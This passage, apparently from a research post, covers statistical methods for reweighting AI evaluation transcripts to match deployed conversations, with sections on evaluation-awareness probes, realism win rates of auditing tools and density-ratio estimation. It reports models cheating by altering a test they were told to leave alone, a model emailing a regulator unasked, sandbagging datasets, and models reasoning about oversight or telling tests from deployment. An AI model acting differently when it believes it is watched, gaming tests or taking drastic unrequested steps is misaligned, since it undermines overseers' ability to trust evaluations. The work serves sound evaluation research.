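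| Balanced accuracy | Total variation, at least | Second moment, at least | Effective size of 1,000 source texts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 1.04 | 962 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5 | 200 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 50 | 20 |

High accuracy therefore rules out precise reweighting, but low accuracy doesn't guarantee that reweighting will be precise. If one kind of request makes up 5% of deployed conversations and 0.005% of evaluation transcripts, and nothing else differs, the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of about 52.5%. Yet the second moment of the density ratio is about 51, so 1,000 evaluation transcripts have an effective sample size of about 20.

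### What OpenAI's detector implies

Both bounds apply to the GPT-5.2 detector that Williams and colleagues used to tell traditional evaluations from production conversations. Take A to be the verdict "production". At the lowest detection rate, 98.9%, P(A) is 0.011, and the 5.38% of production conversations flagged makes Q(A) 0.9462. The bounds are

total variation ≥ 0.9462 − 0.011 ≈ 0.935

E_P[w²] ≥ 0.9462²/0.011 + 0.0538²/0.989 ≈ 81

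The second bound matches the earlier figure of about 12 effective transcripts per 1,000. The detector's balanced accuracy of 96.8% would alone give a bound of only about 15 on the second moment. The bound is much higher because the detector rarely misclassifies an evaluation as production. If the two error rates were swapped, 1,000 transcripts could be worth up to 55 effective transcripts.

The bound is sensitive to small changes in the detection rate. At 99.9%, the second moment would be at least 895, and the 1,000 transcripts would have an effective sample size of about one. At 100%, no finite weights could correct for the shift, but a finite sample can't prove that P(A) is exactly zero. If none of 1,000 transcripts passes for production, P(A) is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the effective sample size is at most about three.

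The detector was given full trajectories (conversations with their replies and tool calls), but the weights depend only on the text before the reply. The bound still applies because GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both settings, so the reply probabilities cancel in the ratio. The probabilities of tool results don't cancel if the tools behave differently in tests.

Other events give weaker bounds on the same weights. In one group of alignment evaluations, 76% of samples contained "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. Using metagaming as the event gives a lower bound of 4.2 on the weights' second moment. Taken alone, this bound would make reweighting look feasible.

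The detector's false alarms in production mostly involved users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Since it seems to have relied largely on obvious format cues, the bound of 81 rules out precise weights based on the full text, including its format. The bound doesn't rule out weights based on topic alone, which might be much less extreme. Those weights would be unbiased if format had no effect on misbehaviour once topic was known.

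Williams and colleagues also simulated deployments to forecast misbehaviour, by regenerating the last reply in real conversations. The detector flagged these replies at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. This gives a lower bound on the second moment that is close to 1, so it rules out almost nothing.

### Evaluation awareness and linear probes

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, often reports an AUC instead of error rates. An AUC also gives a bound. At any threshold, the share of target texts that score above it exceeds the share of source texts that do by at most the total variation distance. This caps the area under the curve that plots one share against the other, and rearranging gives

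total variation ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment. Devbunova gives an AUC of about 0.83 for the models and a human upper bound of about 0.92. These AUCs imply total variation distances of at least 0.42 and 0.60, so the human result establishes a larger minimum shift. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the cues that Needham and colleagues identified, including test-specific terminology, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal interactions.

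Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using linear probes, simple classifiers that score a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Their preferred probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe's AUC may be slightly too high, because they chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset on which they reported the result. The probe flagged 94.2% of prompts from a dataset on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 100% from one on insider trading, but only 37% from a third deception dataset, whose short entries described more realistic situations.

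A classifier that beats baselines using length and special characters may still rely on other format cues. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the evaluations and chat prompts as the deployment examples. The probe flagged 94.5% of real user prompts as evaluations after another model rewrote them as benchmark questions, but it flagged none of the conversational evaluation prompts. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

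When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats in both contexts, it flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts and all of the conversational evaluation prompts. However, those conversational prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format differently, by building a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark. This removes the format cue, but the pairs still differ in explicit wording that a realistic evaluation would leave out.

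These confounds matter less for density ratios than for claims about what a model knows. If the evaluations are multiple-choice questions and the users write free text, the distributions differ whether or not the model infers that it is being tested. The format experiments cast doubt on whether this difference affects behaviour.

### Realism win rates

A judge model can also compare a transcript from an evaluation with one from deployment and pick the one that looks more real. The realism win rate, r, is the share of pairs in which it picks the evaluation transcript. The best possible judge would compare the density ratios of the two transcripts, so no judge can identify the deployment transcript at a rate above the AUC of the true ratio. If r is below 50%, the total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − √(2r). If r is above 50%, reversing the judge's answers would identify the deployment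 transcript more than half the time, so 1 − r replaces r in the bound.

Most of these studies use Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tests another by inventing a scenario and playing the user and the tools. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model criticise each of the auditor's moves and choose the most realistic revision. Williams and colleagues simulated tool results for internal coding work at OpenAI. They gave their simulator the original trajectory, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

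| Study and judge | Win rate before and after | Total variation before and after, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 11.6%, 49.5% | 0.52, 0.005 |
| Kissane and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6%, 32.8% | 0.70, 0.19 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 10%, 26% | 0.55, 0.28 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | 2%, 7% | 0.80, 0.63 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 1%, 6% | 0.86, 0.65 |
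| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 | 66%, 83% | 0.18, 0.42 |

The bounds ignore sampling error, which may be large because the Petri studies used only a few dozen deployment transcripts. The two transcripts in each OpenAI pair shared the same opening, so that row bounds the average distance between their continuations. For Haiku 4.5, a small model, the higher win rate makes the audits easier to separate from real transcripts. (Its figures come from an earlier version of the method with a different auditor.)

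The choice of deployment transcripts also affects the result. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge real conversations involving harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. When the test presented many transcripts at once, the judge sometimes cited the audit's length, apparently because most of the real chats happened to be short.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the task from the environment by recreating tasks from their institute's coding sessions. Most judges then did worse than chance at spotting the recreation, and the best was right 62% of the time. But all the judges could still tell the institute's sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often because the stakes were high. Better simulation can't remove that cue, which would also be present in deployment if the same situation arose.

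Win rates also depend on the order of the transcripts and can disagree with individual scores. In another comparison, Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to pick a synthetic transcript as the real one when it came second in the pair, and Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely. When the same judges scored each transcript on its own, every synthetic transcript scored below every real one. Those scores imply a win rate of 0% for synthetic transcripts, but Sonnet picked them as real in 28% to 45% of pairs, even with the order balanced.

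A win rate of 50% therefore doesn't show that two distributions are equal. A judge that always picked the second transcript would produce it for any two samples, if the order was balanced. A judge would also produce it if half of the simulations were too tidy and it always rejected them, while the other half were too messy and it always preferred them, even if another classifier could identify every simulation. Rare differences barely affect the win rate. A simulator can also be tuned to exploit the weaknesses of a particular judge. Williams and colleagues tuned the prompts of their simulator and their judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% shows that the simulator can fool this judge, but a new judge might detect other differences.

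### Detectable differences and behaviour

None of these tests measures whether the model acts differently. Kissane and colleagues checked this separately, in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 could cheat by altering a test it had been told to leave alone. Their more realistic audits were much harder to tell from deployment, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. They call this result preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being audited or deployed.

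In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, concerning behaviour increased with realism for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but decreased for GPT-5.5. The revisions that raised realism also made the pressure on the model more gradual and the harmful requests less blunt. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original audits largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer included the situations that triggered them. Its improvement therefore can't be attributed to realism alone.

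## Fitting the classifier and checking the weights it gives

A classifier can detect a shift if it beats chance. For its weights to be accurate, its probabilities must also be accurate, especially those close to 0 and 1.

### From two samples to a set of weights

The evaluator first removes duplicates introduced by data collection, such as a conversation logged twice. Genuine repetition should stay. If 2% of deployed conversations consist of the single word "hi", that repetition is part of the target distribution, and keeping only one copy would change the ratio. As in the two-sample test, any later split should keep copies of a text and variants of a template together.

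Next, the evaluator separates the texts that train the classifier from the texts that receive weights. A flexible classifier can memorise its training texts, and it then gives the source texts among them a probability near 0 of coming from the target, and therefore a weight near 0. With only 1,000 graded transcripts, setting half of them aside would be wasteful, so the evaluator uses cross-fitting. The evaluator divides the transcripts into five parts, trains on four, weights the fifth, and repeats this until every part has weights from a classifier that was not trained on it.

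Training minimises the logistic loss, which is −log c(x) for each target text and −log(1 − c(x)) for each source text. At a given text x, the expected total loss is

−n_Q q(x) log c(x) − n_P p(x) log(1 − c(x))

The loss is smallest when c(x) is exactly the calibrated probability that the weight formula needs. The result does not need a separate constraint to normalise it, as Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) point out in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*. But the guarantee assumes very large samples and a classifier flexible enough to represent the true ratio.

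Other losses have the same minimum. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), which aligns language models by estimating a density ratio, allows several of them and uses the logistic loss because it is simple. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses much the same method on an audio problem like the developer's. It trains a logistic regression on embeddings to separate a labelled subset from the deployment pool, then turns the odds into normalised weights.

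The odds still need to be multiplied by n_P/n_Q to correct for sample sizes, with both counts taken from the training data. When the samples are equal in size, this factor is 1 and the odds are already the ratio, which *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025) describes as long familiar in particle physics. The factor is also 1 if the evaluator has weighted the loss so that both samples count equally. Multiplying by n_P/n_Q after weighting the loss this way would make every weight in the developer's problem 100 times too small.

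The correction can't fix a poorly fitted classifier. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites simulations by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the samples differed in size or overlapped poorly. A developer with 1,000 source texts and 100,000 target texts can refit the classifier on the source texts and a random 1,000 of the target texts, then see whether the weights change.

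Then comes calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.9, 90% really come from the target. A common repair for an overconfident classifier is to fit two numbers, a and b, on held-out texts and replace its log odds with a + b × (log odds). In terms of the weights, this is

w_new = A · w_old^b

where A is a constant. An overconfident classifier has b below 1, so calibrating it makes the weights less extreme.

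Correct weights require a calibrated classifier, but calibration is far from sufficient. A classifier that gives every text the same probability, equal to the target's share of the pool, is perfectly calibrated, yet all its weights are 1 even if the two distributions differ. By the averaging identity, calibrated weights are correct for a representation that consists only of the classifier's score.

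The last step divides the weights by their average over the source texts. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, note that an estimated ratio is properly normalised only with infinite data and perfect optimisation. They use the ratio to recover an unknown density, which requires a normalising constant that is hard to compute. With one standard estimator, their estimates of the constant's logarithm ranged from −1,100 to 650, depending on a step-size setting. The evaluator's task is easier because reweighting needs only a sample average. It is useful to record that average before dividing by it, because it is one of the few direct checks on the fit.

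### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose the two samples are equal in size and the classifier raises its probability for a target text from 0.99 to 0.999. The text's weight rises from 99 to 999, but the accuracy doesn't change because both probabilities are above 0.5. The loss on that text falls from 0.010 to 0.001, a small drop compared with the loss of 0.69 per text for a classifier that always outputs 0.5.

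The expected loss penalizes errors in such weights only slightly. Predicting 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 overstates the weight tenfold but adds only 0.014 to the expected loss per text. Predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 adds more, 0.020, although the weight is wrong by a factor of only 1.5.

Only source texts in the same region can correct an overstated weight. Each of them adds 2.3 to the loss when the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, but only one text in 100 there comes from the source. If a sample happens to contain no source texts from that region, every further increase in the probability lowers the training loss, and nothing in the data stops the weight from growing.

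Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, saw a related failure in a classifier they trained to predict how much noise they had added to an image. With the usual loss alone, its probabilities were accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one, even though the loss was low. Adding a second loss on the classifier's gradient fixed this. That second loss relies on the added noise being Gaussian, so it has no direct counterpart for text.

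### The density chasm

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while the density ratio estimated from it is badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020).

Choi and colleagues explain it with two bell curves. Let each text have a single numerical feature x, which follows a normal distribution with mean m in the target and −m in the source, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The true ratio is

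w(x) = exp(2mx)

A logistic regression on x can represent the log density ratio exactly. Its coefficient should be 2m and its intercept 0. The KL divergence is 2m².

Suppose that m is large and every target text in the sample has a positive x while every source text has a negative one. Doubling any positive coefficient then moves every text's predicted probability closer to its correct label and lowers the loss. The best coefficient for this sample is therefore infinite, although the true one is finite. In practice, the software returns a large number that depends on when training stopped. Only texts on the wrong side of zero can keep the estimated coefficient finite, and they quickly become rare as m grows.

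| m | KL divergence (nats) | True coefficient | Texts per distribution for one expected text on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 370 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 15,800 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 1.7 million |

Choi and colleagues show that the number of texts needed grows exponentially in m². At m = 4, about 94% of samples with 1,000 texts from each distribution have no texts on the wrong side.

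Even with unlimited data, the loss flattens around its minimum as m grows. In this example, the curvature of the expected loss at the true coefficient is more than 20,000 times smaller at m = 4 than at m = 1, so a wide range of coefficients gives nearly the same loss. Gutmann and colleagues plot the same effect for two ten-dimensional normal distributions with different spreads. As the spreads grow further apart, the loss flattens around its optimum, although its overall scale hardly changes.

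Embeddings can make samples separable much sooner because they have many dimensions. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 source texts from 1,000 target texts perfectly when each embedding has 1,024 numbers, even if both samples come from the same distribution. The evaluator then has to add a penalty on large coefficients, and the weights depend heavily on its strength. Choosing the strength that minimises the held-out loss is sensible, but that loss is insensitive to the weights that matter most.

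Rhodes and colleagues checked that a finite sample alone is enough to cause the problem. They compared a very narrow normal distribution (standard deviation 0.000001) with a broad one (standard deviation 1). Their classifier had the right form and only one parameter, so they could find the minimum of the loss by searching a grid. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the minimum was still far from the true value. Over the range they plotted, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

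They conclude from their experiments that classification typically works well below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. But 20 nats is not a safe limit, because the divergence of the narrow distribution from the broad one in their own example is only about 13.3 nats.

More importantly, the weights stop being useful well before the divergence reaches the limit for estimating the ratio. The second moment of the weights is at least exp(KL), which is about 485 million at 20 nats. Reweighting 1,000 transcripts would not work at that divergence, even with the exact weights.

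### Telescoping and the multinomial reply

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They construct intermediate distributions, or waymarks, m_1 to m_K, between the target and the source, and write the ratio as a telescoping product:

q/p = (q/m_1) · (m_1/m_2) · … · (m_K/p)

A separate classifier estimates each factor, and the weight is the product of the estimates. In the example with m = 4, three waymarks can divide the gap of 8 into four gaps of 2. Each classifier then separates two distributions with a divergence of 2 nats, and 1,000 texts from each side are enough to estimate its coefficient of 2 with a standard error of about 0.09. The four coefficients add up to the correct value of 8.

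On the narrow and broad distributions, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. It also estimated divergences of up to 80 nats between normal distributions in 320 dimensions, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Telescoping requires a classifier for every step and a search over the number and spacing of the waymarks. In the larger experiments, the classifiers share most of their parameters.

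Waymarks are easy to make for lists of numbers, by taking a weighted sum of a source example and a target example. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues instead take some positions from one example and the rest from the other. They call this especially promising for language but don't test it on text. One difficulty is that half a coding session followed by half a conversation about a divorce reads like neither, so a classifier could recognise the join, and each step would be easy to classify again. Mixing embeddings avoids the join but loses whatever the embeddings leave out.

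A more serious problem, which the original paper acknowledges, is that each classifier learns from two neighbouring waymarks, but the product requires all of them to be accurate on the same text. For reweighting, that text comes from the source, and only the last classifier in the chain has trained on source texts. In the example with m = 4, each classifier still extrapolates correctly because the log ratio is a straight line everywhere, but a neural network might not. Rhodes and colleagues did not find the mismatch to be a problem in their experiments, and they suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers may help.

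In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) built a telescoping chain of four classifiers between two well-separated normal distributions. Each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from the two ends, and their product was inaccurate on those samples too. Yadin and colleagues add that small errors in the individual steps can accumulate. They report that telescoping worked on handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

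Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier to distinguish between the source, the target and several auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The estimated log ratio is the target's score minus the source's. Because the classifier is trained on all the distributions together, the estimate is valid wherever any of them has examples. Srivastava and colleagues compared four methods on pairs of distributions with a known divergence.

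| Setting | True KL (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | Featurized | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 14.9 | 203.3 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 14.2 | 360.4 |
| 40 dimensions | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| 320 dimensions | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 9.2 | 87.8 |

The single classifier estimates a little over 20 nats whether the true value is 80, 200 or 356. An evaluator with that estimate would know that the shift was large but not how large. At a true value of 20 nats, supposedly the edge of the workable range, the estimate is barely half the true value.

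The multinomial method comes closest to the truth in the first three rows, and in the last it is about as far off as telescoping. But a good estimate of the divergence doesn't imply good weights. In the first row, the multinomial method's error is only 1.5%, or 3 nats. Since the divergence is the average log weight over the target, the weights of target examples are too high by a factor of about 21 on average (geometric mean). In the last row, the factor is about 2,300. Normalising the weights removes any part of the error that is the same for every example, but not the rest.

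Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on the error, and they say the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result. In one dimension, they could use a long-tailed distribution that covered the other two. For conversations, someone would have to find or generate text that overlaps with both the evaluation and the deployed traffic. If such text is available, grading some of it may be a better use of the effort.

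### Featurized and path-based estimators

Choi and colleagues' featurized method first trains an invertible generative model on the pooled samples. The model maps both distributions into a region shaped like a standard normal distribution, where an ordinary classifier estimates the ratio. In their experiments, this improved the ratio estimates for toy distributions and for images of digits and characters. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot reduce the divergence between two distributions, and the method did badly in their tests. The map may still make the ratio easier for a particular classifier to fit, but it can't supply the missing examples between the two samples.

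Path-based estimators take telescoping to its limit, with infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Let p_t be a distribution that changes smoothly from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1. Then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log probability of x changes along the path. A neural network learns the time score from interpolated samples, and integrating it along the path gives the log weight.

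Recent work has mostly made this faster and more stable. Yu and colleagues train the network on simpler paths, one for each data point, for which the time score has an exact formula. On images of digits, a training step took 58 milliseconds instead of 347, with similar accuracy. They also bound the error by the sum of two terms, one that falls as the number of points along the path increases and one that depends on the network's error and falls with more data.

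In theory, every path gives the same answer, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* that in practice the answer depends on the path. They trace this to a term that earlier methods treated as a constant, and their method learns a path that makes the term small. The network normally has to run many times for each example. In *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the integral with a weighted sum that needs a single run, and they report that this is up to 68 times as fast as methods that need 75 runs.

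Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, train one generative model to produce examples from either distribution, and track the ratio as the model turns an example back into noise. This avoids building a path between the two distributions. They tested variants on normal distributions in 320 dimensions, where the true divergence is about 82 nats. A plain classifier was off by 27 nats and two variants by about 21, but a variant with extra noise in its training path was off by about 1. On real data the true value is unknown, so an evaluator would have trouble telling which variant is accurate.

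| Remedy | Main extra cost | Data in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| Telescoping | Waymarks and a classifier for every step | Normal distributions, grids of handwritten characters, images |
| Multinomial | Auxiliary samples that overlap with both distributions | Normal and other synthetic distributions, grids of handwritten characters |
| Featurized | An invertible generative model | Normal distributions, images |
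| Path-based | A network that covers the whole path, often with many runs per example | Synthetic distributions, tables of numbers, images |
| Flow-based | A generative model of both distributions | Normal distributions, gene activity in single cells |

None of these tests used text. The character grids, where each position holds one of a fixed set of symbols, are the closest, but they lack the long-range structure of a conversation. The path-based and flow-based methods also need continuous data, so an evaluator would have to apply them to embeddings.

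Even if these methods work on text, the case for using them to reweight is weak. They are most impressive at divergences where even exact weights would be useless. They could help an evaluator measure a shift that large and conclude that reweighting is hopeless, but an ordinary classifier's error rates often show this with less effort. At divergences of one or two nats, where weights can be useful, a simple classifier with well-chosen features and careful calibration is the more obvious starting point.

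### Checks on the fitted weights

An evaluator can test several properties of correct weights without knowing the true ratio. All of the checks should use held-out texts.

True weights average 1 over the source, because E_P[w] = Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = 1. In the earlier example of coding and advice, the correct weights are 0.375 and 3.5. If an overconfident classifier doubles every log weight, the weights become 0.14 and 12.25, and their average is 2.56. Dividing the weights by this average brings the average back to 1 but leaves the ratio between them wrong. Advice transcripts then account for 96% of the total weight, although they make up only 70% of the target, and the estimated failure rate is 2.4% instead of 4.4%.

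An average below 1 is harder to interpret. In the two-bell-curve example with m = 2, most samples of 1,000 source texts have an average below one half even with the exact weights, because the few source texts with very large weights are usually missing from the sample. So a low average can mean that the classifier is wrong, that the source sample lacks these high-weight texts, or both.

The second check compares a feature's weighted source average with its plain target average. The two should match for any feature g(x) that the representation determines, because correct weights satisfy E_P[w g] = E_Q[g]. In the example above, this check would have revealed the overconfident classifier even after normalisation, since the weighted share of advice was 96% instead of 70%. Useful features include the conversation's length, its language, whether it contains code and which tools the system prompt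 lists. The most important features to check are those that predict failures. If the averages differ for a feature that the representation does not determine, the evaluator can add that feature to the classifier's inputs and refit.

Some methods build these checks into the fitting. As Choi and colleagues describe, kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the two samples' average features agree, while the method Sugiyama and colleagues introduced requires the weights to average exactly 1. Passing the corresponding check on the fitting data is then no evidence that the weights are right. With any method, the feature check covers only the features someone thought to list.

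Calibration needs to be checked separately in the tails, because a summary over all texts hides errors in the few that carry most of the weight. How well this check can confirm a large weight depends on the number of source texts near it. Suppose the samples are equal in size and 300 held-out texts have probabilities around 0.99, of which three are source texts. The observed ratio is 297/3 = 99, which matches the predicted weight. But with 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with an expected count anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and so with weights from about 34 to 480. With no source texts in the group, the data would give no upper limit on the weight.

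Finally, the evaluator can refit the classifier with different random seeds and different splits of the data. The evaluator should compare log weights across runs instead of probabilities, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look similar but give very different weights. If a text's log weight ranges from 3 to 5 across runs, its weight ranges from about 20 to 148.

Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, though disagreement is a clear warning. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' tests, the true divergence was 240 nats, but three runs of the featurized method averaged 10.53 with a spread of only 0.03. Runs can all have the same error if they share a representation and a penalty and lack source texts in the same region.

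### A test with a known answer

Language models assign an exact probability to everything they generate, so an evaluator can sample from two models, treat one as the source and the other as the target, and compare the classifier's estimates with the true ratios. A search found no published results of this test, so what follows is only the procedure.

The exact ratio is easy to compute. *Integral Probability Boundaries*, a paper on comparing language models, gives the method: *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) draws both models' replies to prompts from the same distribution, so that the probability of the prompt cancels. If M_Q is the target model, M_P the source model and y_1 to y_n the tokens of a reply to prompt x, then

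log w = Σ_j [log M_Q(y_j | x, y_1 … y_{j−1}) − log M_P(y_j | x, y_1 … y_{j−1})]

Each model needs only one pass over a finished reply to provide all its terms.

The two models should use the same tokens, and the probabilities have to reflect the settings used to generate the text. The simplest choice is to sample at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, since a token that one model can never produce would make the ratio zero or infinite. Two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, and these differences add up over a long reply. Running one model through both programs tests for this, because the log ratios should be close to zero.

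The evaluator generates replies of up to 200 tokens and also cuts them at 10 and 50 tokens. The partial sums of the per-token log ratios are the exact log ratios of the shorter texts, so one set of replies is enough for all three lengths. The evaluator then runs the full classifier procedure at each length, ideally with as many texts as the real problem has.

The difficulty depends on the choice of models. If the two models differ by 0.1 nats per token on average, the divergence is 1 nat at 10 tokens, 5 at 50 and 20 at 200. At 10 tokens, a reasonable classifier should do well. At 50, even the exact weights leave 1,000 texts with an effective sample size of less than seven. At 200, if the log ratios roughly follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 2,000 texts would have a log ratio with the wrong sign, so even a classifier that had found the right feature would have almost no data to estimate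 its coefficient. A second pair of models that differ by 0.01 nats per token would show whether length itself makes estimation harder when the divergence stays at 2 nats or less.

Plotting the estimated log weights against the exact ones shows how large the errors are and whether the classifier is overconfident. But the exact ratio uses the whole text, while the classifier uses only a representation of it, so the two can differ even if the fit is perfect. To separate fitting errors from this difference, the evaluator can group source texts by their estimated weight and average the exact weights in each group. If a group with estimated weights around 5 has exact weights that average 5, the classifier's probabilities are right for the information it uses, and the remaining scatter comes from information its score leaves out. At 200 tokens this comparison will be unreliable, because a handful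 of texts dominate the averages.

The test should also include a quantity that the evaluator can count directly, such as the share of replies that contain an apology. The evaluator can then compare three figures for the target: the direct count, the estimate with exact weights and the estimate with the classifier's weights. If only the last is far from the count, the problem is in the classifier or its representation. If both estimates are far from the count, the source sample is too small or lacks the necessary texts, and a better classifier won't help.

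A classifier that recovers the density ratios between two arbitrary language models may still fail on evaluation transcripts and deployed conversations. For a closer test, the evaluator can fine-tune one copy of a small language model on the source texts and another on the target texts, then sample from both. The two copies will reproduce the actual shift only roughly, and they may miss rare requests. But if the classifier can't recover the known ratios between the copies from samples the same size as the real datasets, the evaluator has little reason to trust its weights on the real texts.

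## Weight variance and how it grows with text length

Even with the exact density ratio for every text, an evaluator could get a useless estimate. The weights can vary so much that a few source texts determine the result, and this is normal for long texts.

### One factor per token

The exact weight of a text of T tokens is the product of its token ratios, w = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_T, where r_t compares the probability of token t, given the tokens before it, under the target and the source. Each factor averages 1 over the source, so the average of its square is 1 plus its variance, written χ². If the factors are independent and share the same χ², the second moment of the weights is

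E_P[w²] = (1 + χ²)^T

In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a version in which χ² differs between positions. They study reinforcement learning, where developers often update a model using replies from an earlier version of it.

A χ² of 0.01 means that a typical token is about 10% more or less likely under the target than under the source. The second moment is then 1.6 at 50 tokens, about 145 at 500 and about 4 × 10⁸ at 2,000. With 1,000 source texts, the effective sample size falls from about 610 at 50 tokens to seven at 500. At 2,000 tokens, it would take about 400 million source texts to match one text from the target. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in long agentic traces, where small differences per token can add up to weights that span several orders of magnitude.

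Real tokens depend on each other, which can make the growth slower or faster than the formula predicts. If χ² stays between a and b after every possible beginning of a text, the second moment lies between (1 + a)^T and (1 + b)^T. The average χ² alone isn't enough to predict the growth, as two examples show.

Suppose the source and target differ only in their mix of topics, as in the earlier example with coding and personal advice, and the topic is clear from the opening words. Then all later factors are 1, and the second moment stays at 2.56 however long the texts are. Treating the words as independent would count the difference in topics again at every word typical of the topic. The word-count weights of Xie and colleagues do this, so they can be far too extreme for long documents.

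Suppose half of all texts are in a style for which the source and target have the same token probabilities, while in the other half χ² is 0.02 at every token. The average χ² is still 0.01, but the second moment at 500 tokens is ½ + ½ × 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 10,000 instead of 145, because nearly all of it comes from the texts where the source and target differ.

The second moment of the weight never falls as a text gets longer, however the factors depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues use this to reduce variance without adding bias. If an outcome depends only on the first t tokens, the product of the first t factors is enough for the weight, because the later factors average 1 and add only noise. An evaluator who wants to know whether replies open with a refusal could compute the weight from the first 50 tokens of each reply and ignore the next 450. This method doesn't help with a failure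 that may occur anywhere in a long session.

### The same growth in an embedding

Replacing the text with an embedding limits the number of factors, but several hundred small differences can still add up. Take an embedding with 768 independent coordinates. Each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is higher by δ in the target. The total separation is D² = 768δ², and

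E_P[w²] = exp(D²), KL = D²/2, AUC = Φ(D/√2)

With δ = 0.05, any one coordinate barely distinguishes the samples (an AUC of 0.514). All 768 together give an AUC of about 0.84, and the second moment of the weights is 6.8, so the effective sample size is 15% of the source sample. With δ = 0.2, the AUC is above 0.9999 and the second moment is about 2 × 10¹³.

In a typical sample of 1,000 source texts at δ = 0.2, the exact weights average about 0.02 instead of 1, and a single text accounts for around two thirds of the total weight. These are the true weights, so classifier error does not contribute.

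The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, which changes D². If all 768 moved together, they would act as a single coordinate, and the second moment at δ = 0.2 would be only 1.04. But a shift along a direction in which texts normally vary little would increase D² more than the independent case suggests.

### How many samples are enough

The second moment of the weights determines the mean squared error, which a few rare, enormous weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead studied how large a sample must be for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. They found that it must be roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to source.

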